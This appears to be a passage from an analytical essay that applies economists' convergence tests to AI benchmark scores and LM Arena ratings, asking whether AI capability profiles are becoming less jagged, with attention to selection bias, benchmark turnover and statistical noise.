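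Real scores follow similar curves. Epoch AI plots them for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest problems) and Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, which are much harder still. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K and 1 percent on the contest problems. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7 percent on the contest problems and 1 percent on FrontierMath, a gap of 6 points. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91 percent on the contest problems and 27 percent on FrontierMath, a gap of 64 points. Mathematics can therefore look like a system's strongest domain or its weakest, depending on which mathematics benchmark is used.

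Using log-odds only partly solves the problem, because real benchmarks have different slopes. Suppose a steep benchmark starts at 12 percent and gains 2 log-odds for each unit of capability, while a shallow one starts at 50 percent and gains 1. After two units, both score 88 percent, and after that the steep one is ahead. So a rise in a single capability can make the lower score catch up with the higher one and then overtake it, even in log-odds.

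Benchmarks can also have different floors. Epoch AI points out that guessing earns 25 percent on a test with four options per question, so a system with no relevant skill may score 25 percent on one benchmark and 0 percent on another.

Ho and colleagues know that one number cannot fully describe a model. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained an average of 71 percent of the variation. Some of the remaining variation looks like real unevenness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A score's distance from its benchmark's curve is better evidence of jaggedness than the gap between a model's raw scores on two benchmarks.

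Models with equal scores near a benchmark's maximum can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by taking problems that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved, and considering only newer models' correct solutions to them, so every model had a perfect score. An AI judge that compared these solutions in pairs could still predict how well the models would do on harder problems. Its predictions had less than a fifth of the squared error of predictions based on the scores alone, although the approach underrated the first reasoning models in early 2025. The study compared different models, but one system's scores of 99 percent on two benchmarks could hide the same kind of gap.

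### A low start as a condition of entry

Some benchmarks start low because their creators removed questions that current models could answer. The clearest case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and expert reviewers and the organizers chose the final set from those.

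Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". Four of the models used to filter the questions still scored between 2.7 and 8.0 percent on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a model can miss a question once and get it right the next time. This regression to the mean can raise a score above zero even when no one has built a better model. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

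The ARC puzzles have a less strict filter. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, followed the rule "easy for humans, hard for AI". They criticized the original benchmark partly because entrants in a 2020 competition had together solved 49 percent of its private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. They designed the new puzzles to resist that method and kept only those that at least two people had solved. In May 2025, the best models scored 3.0 percent, and Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5 percent as noise.

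This rule favors puzzles that most people can solve and machines cannot, so it raises human scores as well as lowering machine scores. Any profile that compares AI with human performance will therefore look more jagged if it includes such a benchmark. The weakness can still be real, but the benchmark's creators chose puzzles that would expose it.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the puzzles, followed them with interactive games that come without instructions. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a check that rejected levels if random play could beat them more than once in 10,000 tries. The best AI model scored 0.50 percent at release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A profile that included these games would show rapid catch-up over those six months, but the foundation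 would not have released a benchmark with a high starting score.

### Countries that were rich in the end

The opposite mistake is to choose units by their final level, as Baumol did in 1986 with his 16 rich countries. Regressing the change in their log income per head from 1870 to 1979 on its 1870 level gives a slope of almost exactly −1. Taken at face value, this means that the income gaps of 1870 had no effect on incomes in 1979.

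In his 1988 reply, De Long used the countries that were at least as rich in 1870 as Finland, the second-poorest in Baumol's sample. This removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. The added countries had looked like plausible members of the rich world in 1870, but many had since fallen behind. The slope weakened to about −0.57, and De Long showed that moderate errors in the 1870 figures could account for the remaining slope.

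If a sample includes only units that finish at the same level, a unit that started one point lower must have gained one point more. This selection alone produces a slope of −1 when gains are regressed on starting scores.

A review of saturated benchmarks has the same flaw. Take six invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 95 | 85 |
| Q | 20 | 96 | 76 |
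| R | 30 | 94 | 64 |
| S | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| T | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| U | 30 | 52 | 22 |

The average gain is 43 points whether a benchmark started at 10, 20 or 30, so the catch-up slope for all six is zero. The spread of their scores grows from 8.2 to 34.1. But someone who reviewed only the saturated benchmarks, P, Q and R, would find a slope of −1.05 and a spread that falls from 8.2 to 0.8.

An analysis of saturated benchmarks alone would omit every benchmark on which progress had been slow. Such an analysis is tempting because saturated benchmarks make the best stories about progress and are common. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

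### Old tests out, new tests in

Once a benchmark saturates, researchers tend to replace it with a harder one. The ARC-AGI series tries to measure the gap between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". Replacing benchmarks is a sensible way to find out what AI still cannot do, but it makes trends in the spread of scores hard to interpret, because a new benchmark can suddenly change a profile.

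In its high-effort setting, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 3.0 percent on the newer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Epoch AI gives it 77 percent on the contest mathematics problems in the same setting. In a profile with just mathematics and puzzles, replacing the old puzzles with the new ones raises the spread from 21 points to 37.

Steady turnover of benchmarks can keep the spread constant indefinitely. In the earlier example, three benchmarks at 12, 50 and 88 percent rise to 50, 88 and 98 after one period. If researchers then replace the one at 98 with a new one at 12, the scores are again 12, 50 and 88, with a spread of 31. If this repeats every period, the weakest scores in the current set keep rising but the spread stays at 31, whereas the spread of the original three falls to 21 after the first period. The system's progress is the same in both cases, and in log-odds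 its original three scores are exactly as far apart as before.

This is why a comparison needs a balanced panel, though even using the same three benchmark names may not guarantee one. Phan and colleagues planned a regularly updated version of their exam, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the ceiling of the original. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organizers have replaced some of the exam's easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. A system could score lower on the new version without losing any ability.

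### Effort aimed at weak spots

So far the system's abilities have stayed equally uneven while its scores changed. Weak domains can also catch up because people work on them. A low score on a well-known benchmark attracts such work, sometimes with the help of prize money. The ARC Prize competition of 2024 offered more than $1 million and drew 1,430 teams. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 had stayed around 34 percent until early that year, and the winning entry reached 53.5 percent. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA won with 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, using a small model with 4 billion parameters that it trained on artificially generated puzzles.

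Large developers can do the same on a much bigger scale. *ARC-AGI-3* sets out the procedure:

1. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then starts again.

Millions of puzzles can cover the possibilities so densely that little in the real test is new. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numerical code for colors, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This suggests that the training data included ARC material, but it is much weaker evidence that developers trained for the benchmark deliberately.

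Gains of this kind are real because the system now solves puzzles it used to fail, but they may not extend far beyond those puzzles. The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 on its interactive games with and without a harness, which is software around the model. Researchers had built the harness with three of the public games in mind. In a variant of one game, it raised the score from 0.0 to 97.1 percent. In another game, the model scored 0.0 percent either way. Help designed for a weakness had turned two equally low scores into the highest and lowest in a profile.

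Developers also have no reason to stop improving a weak domain once its scores match the others. If they have built a way to generate and check practice problems, it will keep working, and the domain can overtake others that are harder to train for.

### Three benchmarks that started near zero

ARC-AGI-2, Tier 4 of FrontierMath (its hardest mathematics problems) and the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam all had low scores in early or mid-2025. These are the best reported scores then and by September 2026:

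| Benchmark | 2025 | September 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0 (May) | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5 (July) | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4 (early 2025) | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| Mean | 7.1 | 84.7 | 77.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 16.5 | |

The 2025 scores for ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam come from the papers that introduced those benchmarks. Both FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The later figure is GPT-6 Astra's score. The model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

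The slopes and spreads here are new calculations. The two lowest scores gained almost twice as much as the highest, and the catch-up slope is about −4.5. But the spread nearly quadrupled. The variance equation shows why:

$$271.8 = (1-4.548)^2 \times 20.3 + V_u = 255.6 + 16.2 .$$

Scatter around the fitted line contributes 6 percent of the final variance. The rest comes from benchmarks with lower starting scores overtaking those with higher ones, which widens the spread once the slope is below −2. Humanity's Last Exam started 8 points above the next-best score and ended 34 points below it.

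The low starting scores made this result likely. When three benchmarks all start near zero, their scores are already close together, so almost any difference in how fast they rise will widen the spread.

The wider spread does not prove that AI has become more jagged. In log-odds, the ARC and FrontierMath scores each rose by about 6.5 and the Humanity's Last Exam score by 2.3, while the spread doubled from 0.67 to 1.38. Equal progress on equally steep curves cannot explain this pattern, but a single rising capability would produce roughly these numbers if the exam's curve were a little over a third as steep as the other two. That is plausible for an exam whose questions range from ballet to quantum mechanics and probably vary widely in difficulty.

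The figures also have several weaknesses as data:

- Someone picked these three benchmarks after the fact, partly because two of them had risen so dramatically. With only three units, a different choice could reverse the result.
- The best score on each benchmark may belong to a different system, so the columns describe the frontier of AI and not one system's capability profile.
- The starting dates differ by several months. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) leaderboard already had a top score of 18.57 percent on April 1. Starting from that figure, the slope is −3.3 and the spread goes from 6.9 to 16.5.
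- FrontierMath Tier 4 changed in between. The 2025 score refers to the original 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, the revised set has 43, after corrections to errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

The September 2026 scores for ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam are the least well documented in the table, but the widening does not depend on their exact values. If the other two scores are held fixed, no ARC-AGI-2 score could bring the final spread below 14.8. The Humanity's Last Exam score would have to be about 87 percent, rather than 61.4 percent, for the spread to have stayed the same.

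Even a system that answered every question correctly might not score 87. In an audit of a sample of the public questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4 percent of the time. If the official answer is wrong in all those cases, such a system would score about 85.

The next scores on these three benchmarks are nevertheless fairly predictable. ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 have almost no room left to rise, while Humanity's Last Exam has plenty. If its score reaches 85 percent and the other two don't change, the spread will fall from 16.5 to 5.4, and the frontier will appear to have evened out because two of the three benchmarks can no longer measure improvement.

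## Catch-up between AI developers, category by category

Unlike benchmarks, ratings built from head-to-head votes have no maximum score. LM Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, publishes such ratings overall and for categories such as coding. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used these ratings to run a catch-up regression much like those economists run on incomes. They compare different developers' models within each category, so their results can show whether Google is catching up with OpenAI in coding, but not whether a Google model's coding is catching up with its own creative writing.

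The ratings do not show whether a model is better in one category than in another. Within each category, only the differences between models' ratings matter. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes against its rival. Adding 50 points to every model's coding rating would not change these predictions, so a model rated 1,400 in coding and 1,350 in creative writing is not necessarily better at coding.

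### Twelve developers and 106 releases

The data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues use the eight categories with consistent data since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations and English. Several of these are kinds of prompt rather than capability domains, and one vote can count in more than one category.

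A developer's flagship is its model with the highest overall rating, and a flagship release is any change in which model that is. The regression includes the 12 developers with at least four such releases, counting only new flagships that had been out for at least 56 days, so that their ratings had time to settle. This gives 106 releases and, with eight categories each, 848 observations. The regression is

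$$\Delta\theta_{ikt} = \eta_{ik} + \gamma_{kt} + \beta\,g_{ikt} + \varepsilon_{ikt}.$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the new flagship's rating in category *k* minus the old one's, and *g* is the old flagship's gap to the best rival among the 12 developers just before the release. The term η gives each developer its own constant in each category, such as one for Anthropic in coding. The term γ gives each category its own constant in each calendar quarter *t*, so it absorbs, for example, anything that raised every developer's coding rating at once. Because *g* measures how far the old flagship trailed the best rival, rather than its starting rating, a positive β means catch-up.

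The estimate is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.117. A developer that trailed by 10 points more therefore gained 4.8 points more at its next release, with the constants held fixed. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and steepest among weaker models. Raman and colleagues also tried several variations:

| Version of the regression | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, gap to best rival | 0.480 | 0.117 |
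| Gap to second-best rival | 0.485 | 0.120 |
| Gap to average of top three rivals | 0.521 | 0.117 |
| Releases in 2025 only | 0.455 | 0.114 |
| Releases in 2026 only | 0.849 | 0.096 |
| First set of alternating releases | 0.500 | 0.155 |
| Second set of alternating releases | 0.331 | 0.105 |
| With a constant for each release | 0.949 | 0.115 |

### A crowded frontier with lasting specialties

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-rated model and the 10th, averaged across categories, shrank by 53 percent. The gap to the 20th shrank by 61 percent and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Usage also became more evenly spread among developers on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The effective number of developers there, a count that gives more weight to those with more traffic,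 rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

This crowding is weaker evidence of sigma-convergence than it looks, because the list of models is not a balanced panel. The 50th model is average in a list of 100 but in the top eighth of a list of 400. If ratings follow a normal distribution with an unchanged standard deviation, growing the list from 100 to 400 models shrinks the expected gap between first and 50th by more than a quarter.

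To measure specialization, Raman and colleagues split each developer's best rating in a category into three parts: the developer's overall strength, the category's average and a remainder. A remainder of +15 in creative writing means the developer's best rating there is 15 points higher than the other two parts would predict. Google and Meta tend to have positive remainders in creative writing and multi-turn conversations and negative ones in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic are relatively strong in instruction following and longer queries but relatively weak in English. Across all developers, profiles of remainders are about as similar to one another as they would be if the remainders were shuffled at random within each category.

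In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the remainder kept the same sign in every quarter. (That number of pairs implies 13 developers, although the study elsewhere mentions 14.) If signs were random each quarter, almost no pairs would do this over the eleven calendar quarters in the data. But the advantages need not be permanent. If each remainder had a correlation of 0.9 with its value in the previous quarter and no permanent part, more than a fifth of pairs would still keep one sign throughout.

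The overall size of a developer's remainders rose at first and later fell. Raman and colleagues measure it as the square root of the sum of the eight squared remainders, which is proportional to their standard deviation. The later fall is therefore the closest thing in the study to sigma-convergence within a capability profile. However, the remainders only measure how developers differ from each other. If every developer's models were equally bad at mathematics, all the mathematics remainders would be zero despite the weakness. Prunty and colleagues' finding that abilities vary more than model families suggests that such shared weaknesses could be a large part of jaggedness.

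### Why specialties can survive catch-up

The regression includes a separate constant for each developer in each category, so developers can catch up and still have lasting specialties. A positive β then means that developers return to their own usual positions, which is conditional beta-convergence.

Suppose a developer usually trails the best rival in coding by 40 points, but its current flagship trails by 60. With a slope of 0.48, about half of the extra 20 points should disappear at each release, so the gap goes from 60 to 50, 45 and 43 and settles at 40. If a developer usually leads by 20 points but currently leads by 40, its lead should shrink to about 30 at the next release. A developer whose constant is 10 points lower than another's will settle about 21 points (10/0.48) further behind.

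Pesaran and Smith (2026) describe the same distinction for countries in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*. They explain that a regression with constants for each country and each year measures convergence to parallel paths, which can remain apart forever. Using data on 157 countries from 1950 to 2019, they estimate a speed of 0.3 to 0.6 percent a year without country constants and about 3 percent with them. The estimate rises to about 11 percent when each country also has its own growth trend and speed of adjustment. They regard the two lower figures as biased towards zero. But as in the earlier dispute over country fixed effects, the higher figures do not show whether the countries' own paths are getting closer together.

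Another of Raman and colleagues' regressions supports this interpretation. It predicts the new flagship's rating from the old flagship's rating and the best rival's rating, as separate variables. The coefficient on the old rating is 0.363, so about 64 percent of a deviation from the developer's norm disappears at the next release. If developers were responding to the gap itself, a rival one point stronger should add about 0.64 points to the new rating, but the estimate is −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116. Raman and colleagues conclude that developers improve where they are weak rather than where rivals are strong. "Weak" here means below the developer's own norm, so the regression provides little evidence on whether developers are closing their usual gaps to rivals.

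The study's theory describes a stronger kind of catch-up. It treats developers as players in a game, dividing their investment among capabilities to win more comparisons. Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each capability can end up with the same profile, while those with advantages in different capabilities may specialize. Raman and colleagues also prove that every gap to the leader eventually vanishes in every category, eliminating specialties, if returns to investment diminish and developers' gains remain large enough relative to their gaps. But the theorem concerns total gains, while the regression removes each developer's usual gain before estimating the slope, so a slope of 0.48 doesn't show that the theorem's condition holds. Raman and colleagues do not claim to have tested their theory's assumptions.

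### Removing the noise in the votes

Even a return to the developer's own norm could be regression to the mean caused by noisy ratings. If an unlucky run of votes puts the old flagship's coding rating 10 points too low, its gap to the best rival and its successor's gain will both be 10 points too large.

Raman and colleagues correct for this with the noise variances that LM Arena reports. Apart from an adjustment for sample size, the corrected slope is

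$$\beta_c = \frac{C - v_{\text{old}}}{V - v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{rival}}},$$

where *C* is the covariance of gain and gap, *V* is the variance of the gap, and the two *v*s are the noise variances of the old flagship's and the rival's ratings. The correction lowers the slope only from 0.487 to 0.480. Raman and colleagues attribute the small change to the gaps varying much more than the noise.

The arithmetic does not support that inference. If the two noise variances are equal, noise adds twice as much to *V* as to *C*, which pulls any slope towards one half. The estimate of 0.487 is already close to one half, so removing the noise barely changes it. The corrected slope would be 0.484 if the noise variance in each rating were 10 percent of *V*, and 0.478 if it were 20 percent.

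Their split-half test is better evidence. They randomly divided 116,257 individual comparisons into two halves and calculated ratings from each. A model is equally good in both halves, so any slope relating its apparent improvement between halves to its gap in the first must come from noise. Over 20 random splits, the average slope was 0.099, and the correction formula predicted 0.139. Both are well below 0.48, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the result.

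The split-half test covers only April to July 2025 and three of the eight categories, plus the overall rating. Its spurious slope also depends on how much the gaps vary. The main regression removes lasting differences between developers, which reduces the real variation in the gaps but not the noise. Unless the test also removed those differences, noise could matter more in the main regression than 0.099 suggests.

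### Real fluctuations between releases

Neither the correction nor the split-half test can detect real but temporary fluctuations, the other source of transitory variation. Both halves contain votes on the same models from the same months, so a temporary slump affects both equally.

Such fluctuations do occur. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena (2025) charted the same models' ratings over time, overall and in categories such as coding and creative writing. It fixed one model's rating at 1,114 to keep the scale comparable, but other models' ratings still shifted, partly because users' preferences changed. The website also introduced a new interface on May 27, 2025, in the middle of the period covered by the split-half test. If a passing change in users' preferences lowers an old flagship's rating just before its replacement is released, the new model will seem to have caught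 up.

Developers' choices about what to release can add to the problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LM Arena let a few favored companies test many variants privately and release only the best performer. That variant's score is partly due to luck, and the reported noise variances do not account for this selection. New votes over a 56-day wait should reduce the effect of luck, but some of these variants may also have suited users' tastes only at the time of the test.

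The steepest slope in the table, 0.949, fits this explanation well. Adding a constant for each release removes the new flagship's average gain and leaves only how its gains differ across categories. Suppose a developer's flagships usually rate 10 points higher in coding than their overall strength would suggest, but one rates only 2 points higher. A slope of 0.949 implies that the next will rate about 9.6 points higher. This is almost exactly what would happen if each release varied randomly around the developer's usual profile, independently of the last one. Developers who quickly repaired every weakness would produce the same slope, but only if they also lost unusual strengths just as quickly.

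### The bias of short panels

Giving every developer its own constant in every category creates another problem, even when ratings are measured perfectly. For example, coding ratings might wander at random, with no pull towards any norm, in data that cover only two releases per developer. If a developer's rating rises by 10 points at the first release, it starts the second release 10 points higher and its next change averages zero, so the larger gain came from the lower start. If the rating falls by 10 points instead, the loss came from the higher start, and the average change from the lower start is zero. In both cases the developer appears to gain more from a lower start, so the regression estimates a complete return to a norm that doesn't exist.

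Longer panels weaken this bias, but adding more developers does not remove it. Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived formulas for its size. The 12 developers average about nine releases each, which gives the following results:

| True share of a deviation that disappears at each release | Slope the regression would show |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 |
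| 1.00 | 1.11 |

These new, rough calculations assume exactly nine releases per developer and ignore changes in the rivals' ratings. They suggest that the reported slope of 0.48 could correspond to a true slope of about 0.25. Checking the leaderboard more often would not help, because only new releases add information. Barro similarly points out that replacing ten-year observations of growth with annual ones does not lengthen the effective panel. Economists have developed estimators for this problem, including one in *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models*, and researchers could try them on the LM Arena data.

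Dropping the constants would introduce the opposite error. Barro explains that rich countries tend to have lasting advantages, and that leaving these out of a regression makes convergence look slower than it is. Pesaran and Smith identify another downward bias that remains even with the constants. If some developers steadily gain ground in a category while others lose it, the drift looks like a failure to return to the norm, so the regression understates the speed of return.

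The short-panel bias is easier to quantify than the bias from drift, and it is large here. The main estimate is only about one and a half standard errors above the 0.30 that random wandering would produce. The slope of 0.949 is much too high for random wandering to explain, and the same rough adjustment lowers it only to about 0.8. Unusual strengths and weaknesses in particular categories therefore seem to fade quickly, although the usual differences between developers may remain.

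## How to test whether a capability profile is evening out

Any test of whether one system's capability profile is evening out depends on choices made before the first calculation. Five precautions follow from the mistakes that economists and benchmark users have already made:

1. Fix the domains and their weights before looking at the scores. Anyone who picks benchmarks afterwards can produce convergence, as Baumol did by accident with his 16 rich countries.
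2. Use the same domains, and the same questions within them, at every date. Replacing a test with a harder one changes the spread even if the system has not changed.
3. Choose one scale, explain the choice and use it for both the slope and the spread. If two scales are equally defensible, report both, because points and ratios gave opposite verdicts on GPT-4 and GPT-5.
4. Report the spread at every date, with the catch-up slope for each interval beside it. The spread answers the question, and the slope helps to explain the answer.
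5. Estimate each domain's starting level from data that play no part in measuring its gain. Otherwise, noise in the first score will look like catch-up.

World incomes show why a test for convergence needs more than two dates. In the 84-country panel of *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, the variance of log income was 0.924 in 1960, 1.918 in 2008 and 1.764 in 2019. It almost doubled between 1960 and 2019, but fell by 8 percent between 2008 and 2019. The slope over the whole period is close to zero because richer countries grew faster until 2000 and poorer ones grew faster afterwards. Comparing two AI models released years apart could hide the same kind of reversal.

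### A separate measure of the starting level

Noise in the first score can make catch-up look larger than it is, a problem that also affects medical research. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) compare several ways to prevent this in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*.

One remedy is to test the first model twice, using one result as the starting level and the other to calculate the gain. The errors in the two results are independent, so they no longer create a negative slope where none exists. The split-half test on LM Arena votes relied on the same independence. But noise in the result used as the starting level still pulls the slope towards zero. If the true slope is −0.4 and noise makes up 30 percent of the variance in starting scores, the usual regression gives −0.58 and the regression with a separate starting level gives −0.28.

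If we know the share of noise, *k*, we can correct the usual slope directly:

$$b = \frac{b_{\text{observed}} + k}{1-k} .$$

In the example, the correction gives (−0.58 + 0.30)/0.70 = −0.4, the true value. Chiolero and colleagues, who credit the correction to Blomqvist, tried it on simulated body-mass data for 500 children. It recovered the true relationship on average when the noise estimate was accurate.

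Nobody has published the noise in GPT-4's ten domain scores, but if it made up 29 percent of the variance, correcting for it would change the observed slope of −0.29 to zero. That much noise corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 points on the ten-point scale, which is possible when people grade the systems by hand. Smith gives a formula for the full range of slopes when the amount of noise is unknown, which for these scores is −0.29 to +0.92. The upper end would require noise to make up 63 percent of the variance, which is hard to believe.

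Real but temporary weaknesses remain when a researcher retests the same model. To account for them, the researcher could take the starting levels from an earlier model and measure the gains between two later ones.

### Comparing the spread at two dates

Friedman's suggestion of sorting units by their average level, instead of their first or last, leads to a simple test of whether the spread changed. It rests on the identity

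$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1 - x_0,\; x_1 + x_0) = V_1 - V_0 ,$$

where Cov is the covariance, the average product of two variables' distances from their means. Multiplying out the left side gives $V_1$, minus $V_0$, and two cross terms that cancel. The gain therefore correlates positively with the sum of the two levels if the spread widened and negatively if it narrowed. The midpoint is half the sum, so the correlation with the midpoint is the same. For the three invented systems that shared a catch-up slope of −0.4, the midpoint correlation is −1 for A, which became more even, zero for C, which did not change, and +0.09 for B, which became slightly less even.

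W. A. Morgan and E. J. G. Pitman each published a test based on this identity in 1939. With *n* domains and a midpoint correlation $r_m$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{r_m\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r_m^2}} .$$

The further *t* is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the change in spread to chance. With ten domains, a *t* above 2.31 or below −2.31 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, meaning that a result this extreme would occur at most 5 percent of the time if the true spread had not changed. The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed. If extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution, the test produces too many false positives, and adding more units does not fix this.

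The midpoint regression is a poor measure of catch-up. Chiolero and colleagues found that it usually missed the true relationship between starting level and change, because it estimates a different quantity. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* recommends reporting the ratio of the variances at the two dates and the correlation between the scores at those dates. This is sensible for capability profiles too, because readers can calculate the catch-up slope from those two numbers.

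### GPT-4 and GPT-5 again

The ten-domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* have a catch-up slope of −0.29, and their spread grew from 2.69 to 3.13. All the test results below are new calculations.

Neither the catch-up nor the widening is distinguishable from chance. The slope has a standard error of 0.33, and a slope at least this far from zero would appear about 40 percent of the time if starting scores had no true relationship with gains. The midpoint correlation is +0.19 and *t* is 0.55, so a change in spread at least this large would appear about 60 percent of the time if the true spread had stayed the same. If GPT-5's total is 58 instead of 57, *t* lies between 0.35 and 0.71, depending on which domain gets the extra point.

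The spread may still have changed. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of changes that the test would not reject, runs from a 37 percent fall to a 114 percent rise. With ten domains and this correlation between the two models, the measured spread would have had to fall by at least 46 percent for the narrowing to be significant.

### Why the two variances are not independent

In 1994 the economist Frank Lichtenberg proposed a different test, which divides the variance at the first date by the variance at the last and compares the ratio with the F distribution. That distribution describes how much the ratio of two independent sample variances varies by chance. Carree and Klomp (1997) pointed out in *Testing The Convergence Hypothesis* that the two variances are not independent, because they come from the same countries.

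A country that is unusually rich at the first date tends to be rich at the last date too, so it raises both variances. Chance differences therefore partly cancel in the ratio of the two variances, which varies less than Lichtenberg assumed. His test therefore misses real convergence, especially over short periods, when countries have had little time to change rank. Lichtenberg had rejected convergence for 22 OECD countries between 1960 and 1985, but Carree and Klomp applied two other tests to the same countries and period and claimed strong evidence for it.

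In a capability profile with ten domains, the spread must fall by about half to be significant in a two-sided F test at the 5 percent level. If the domain scores have a correlation of 0.9 between dates, the Pitman-Morgan test requires a fall of only 29 percent.

### Tests for longer series

Two dates cannot show whether the spread is still shrinking or has levelled off. Phillips and Sul (2007), in *Transition Modeling and Econometric Convergence Tests*, designed a test for this purpose. They divide each unit's level by the average at that date, then calculate $H_t$, the average squared distance of these ratios from one. After dropping roughly the first 30 percent of the dates, they fit

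$$\log\frac{H_1}{H_t} - 2\log\log(t+1) = a + c\,\log t + u_t .$$

If the units are converging on the same path, $H_t$ keeps shrinking and the left side keeps growing. If $H_t$ levels off above zero, the term $2\log\log(t+1)$ makes the left side fall and *c* tends to be negative. Phillips and Sul reject convergence when *c* is more than 1.65 standard errors below zero. They applied the test to the cost of living in 19 American cities and found no convergence.

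The test needs many dates because, until late in the series, a slowly vanishing spread looks much like one that is levelling off. With two dates, a line fits perfectly and leaves no scatter from which to estimate a standard error. With ten model releases, the regression would use eight. The test also starts by assuming convergence and will often fail to reject it when the series is short and noisy, so that result would be weak evidence that a system was becoming more even.

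Another problem is that $H_t$ can fall while the gaps in points grow, because it is the square of the ratio of the spread to the mean. This happened to the ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Kong, Phillips and Sul (2019), in *Weak σ-Convergence*, offer a better method for scores with a maximum. They point out that the earlier test suits data that share a lasting trend, such as national incomes, but not bounded responses from laboratory experiments. They instead remove influences common to all units, then regress the variance itself on time. A negative slope is evidence of convergence if it is significant under a standard error that allows for correlation between successive dates. They present this as Hotelling's "real test". The method still requires a reasonably long series, and it cannot distinguish a system becoming more even from benchmarks that are all saturating.

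### Where the domains moved

The spread can also fall while the domains split into groups. Suppose the scores in four domains go from 20, 40, 60 and 80 to 35, 35, 65 and 65. The standard deviation falls from 22.4 to 15, but the domains now form two groups 30 points apart. Phillips and Sul warn that units can converge within groups while the groups stay apart.

Quah preferred to use a transition matrix to track movements across the whole distribution. He sorted countries into income classes and recorded how many moved from each class to every other. For the ten domains, we can use three classes: more than two points below the model's own average, within two points of it, and more than two points above it.

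| Position in GPT-4 | Below average in GPT-5 | Near average in GPT-5 | Above average in GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average (4 domains) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Near average (4 domains) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Above average (2 domains) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Three of the four weakest domains rose to near the average, but among the domains in the middle, speed fell behind and mathematics moved ahead. The increase in spread alone does not show both changes.

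Economists often convert such counts into probabilities and apply them repeatedly to project a long-run distribution. No domain left the top class, so this method would eventually put all ten domains well above their own average, which is impossible. The matrix is a useful description, but it needs many more movements before it can support a forecast.

### Domains that nobody sampled

A significance test usually uses a random sample to draw a conclusion about a larger population. The ten domains come from a theory of human intelligence, not from a random sample of all possible abilities, so it is unclear what the 60 percent figure means for AI capabilities in general. Economists face the same problem with countries and industries. *International Convergence and Divergence of Material Input Structures* uses critical values from the F distribution only to separate large changes from small ones,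 because a genuine test would need unrealistic assumptions.

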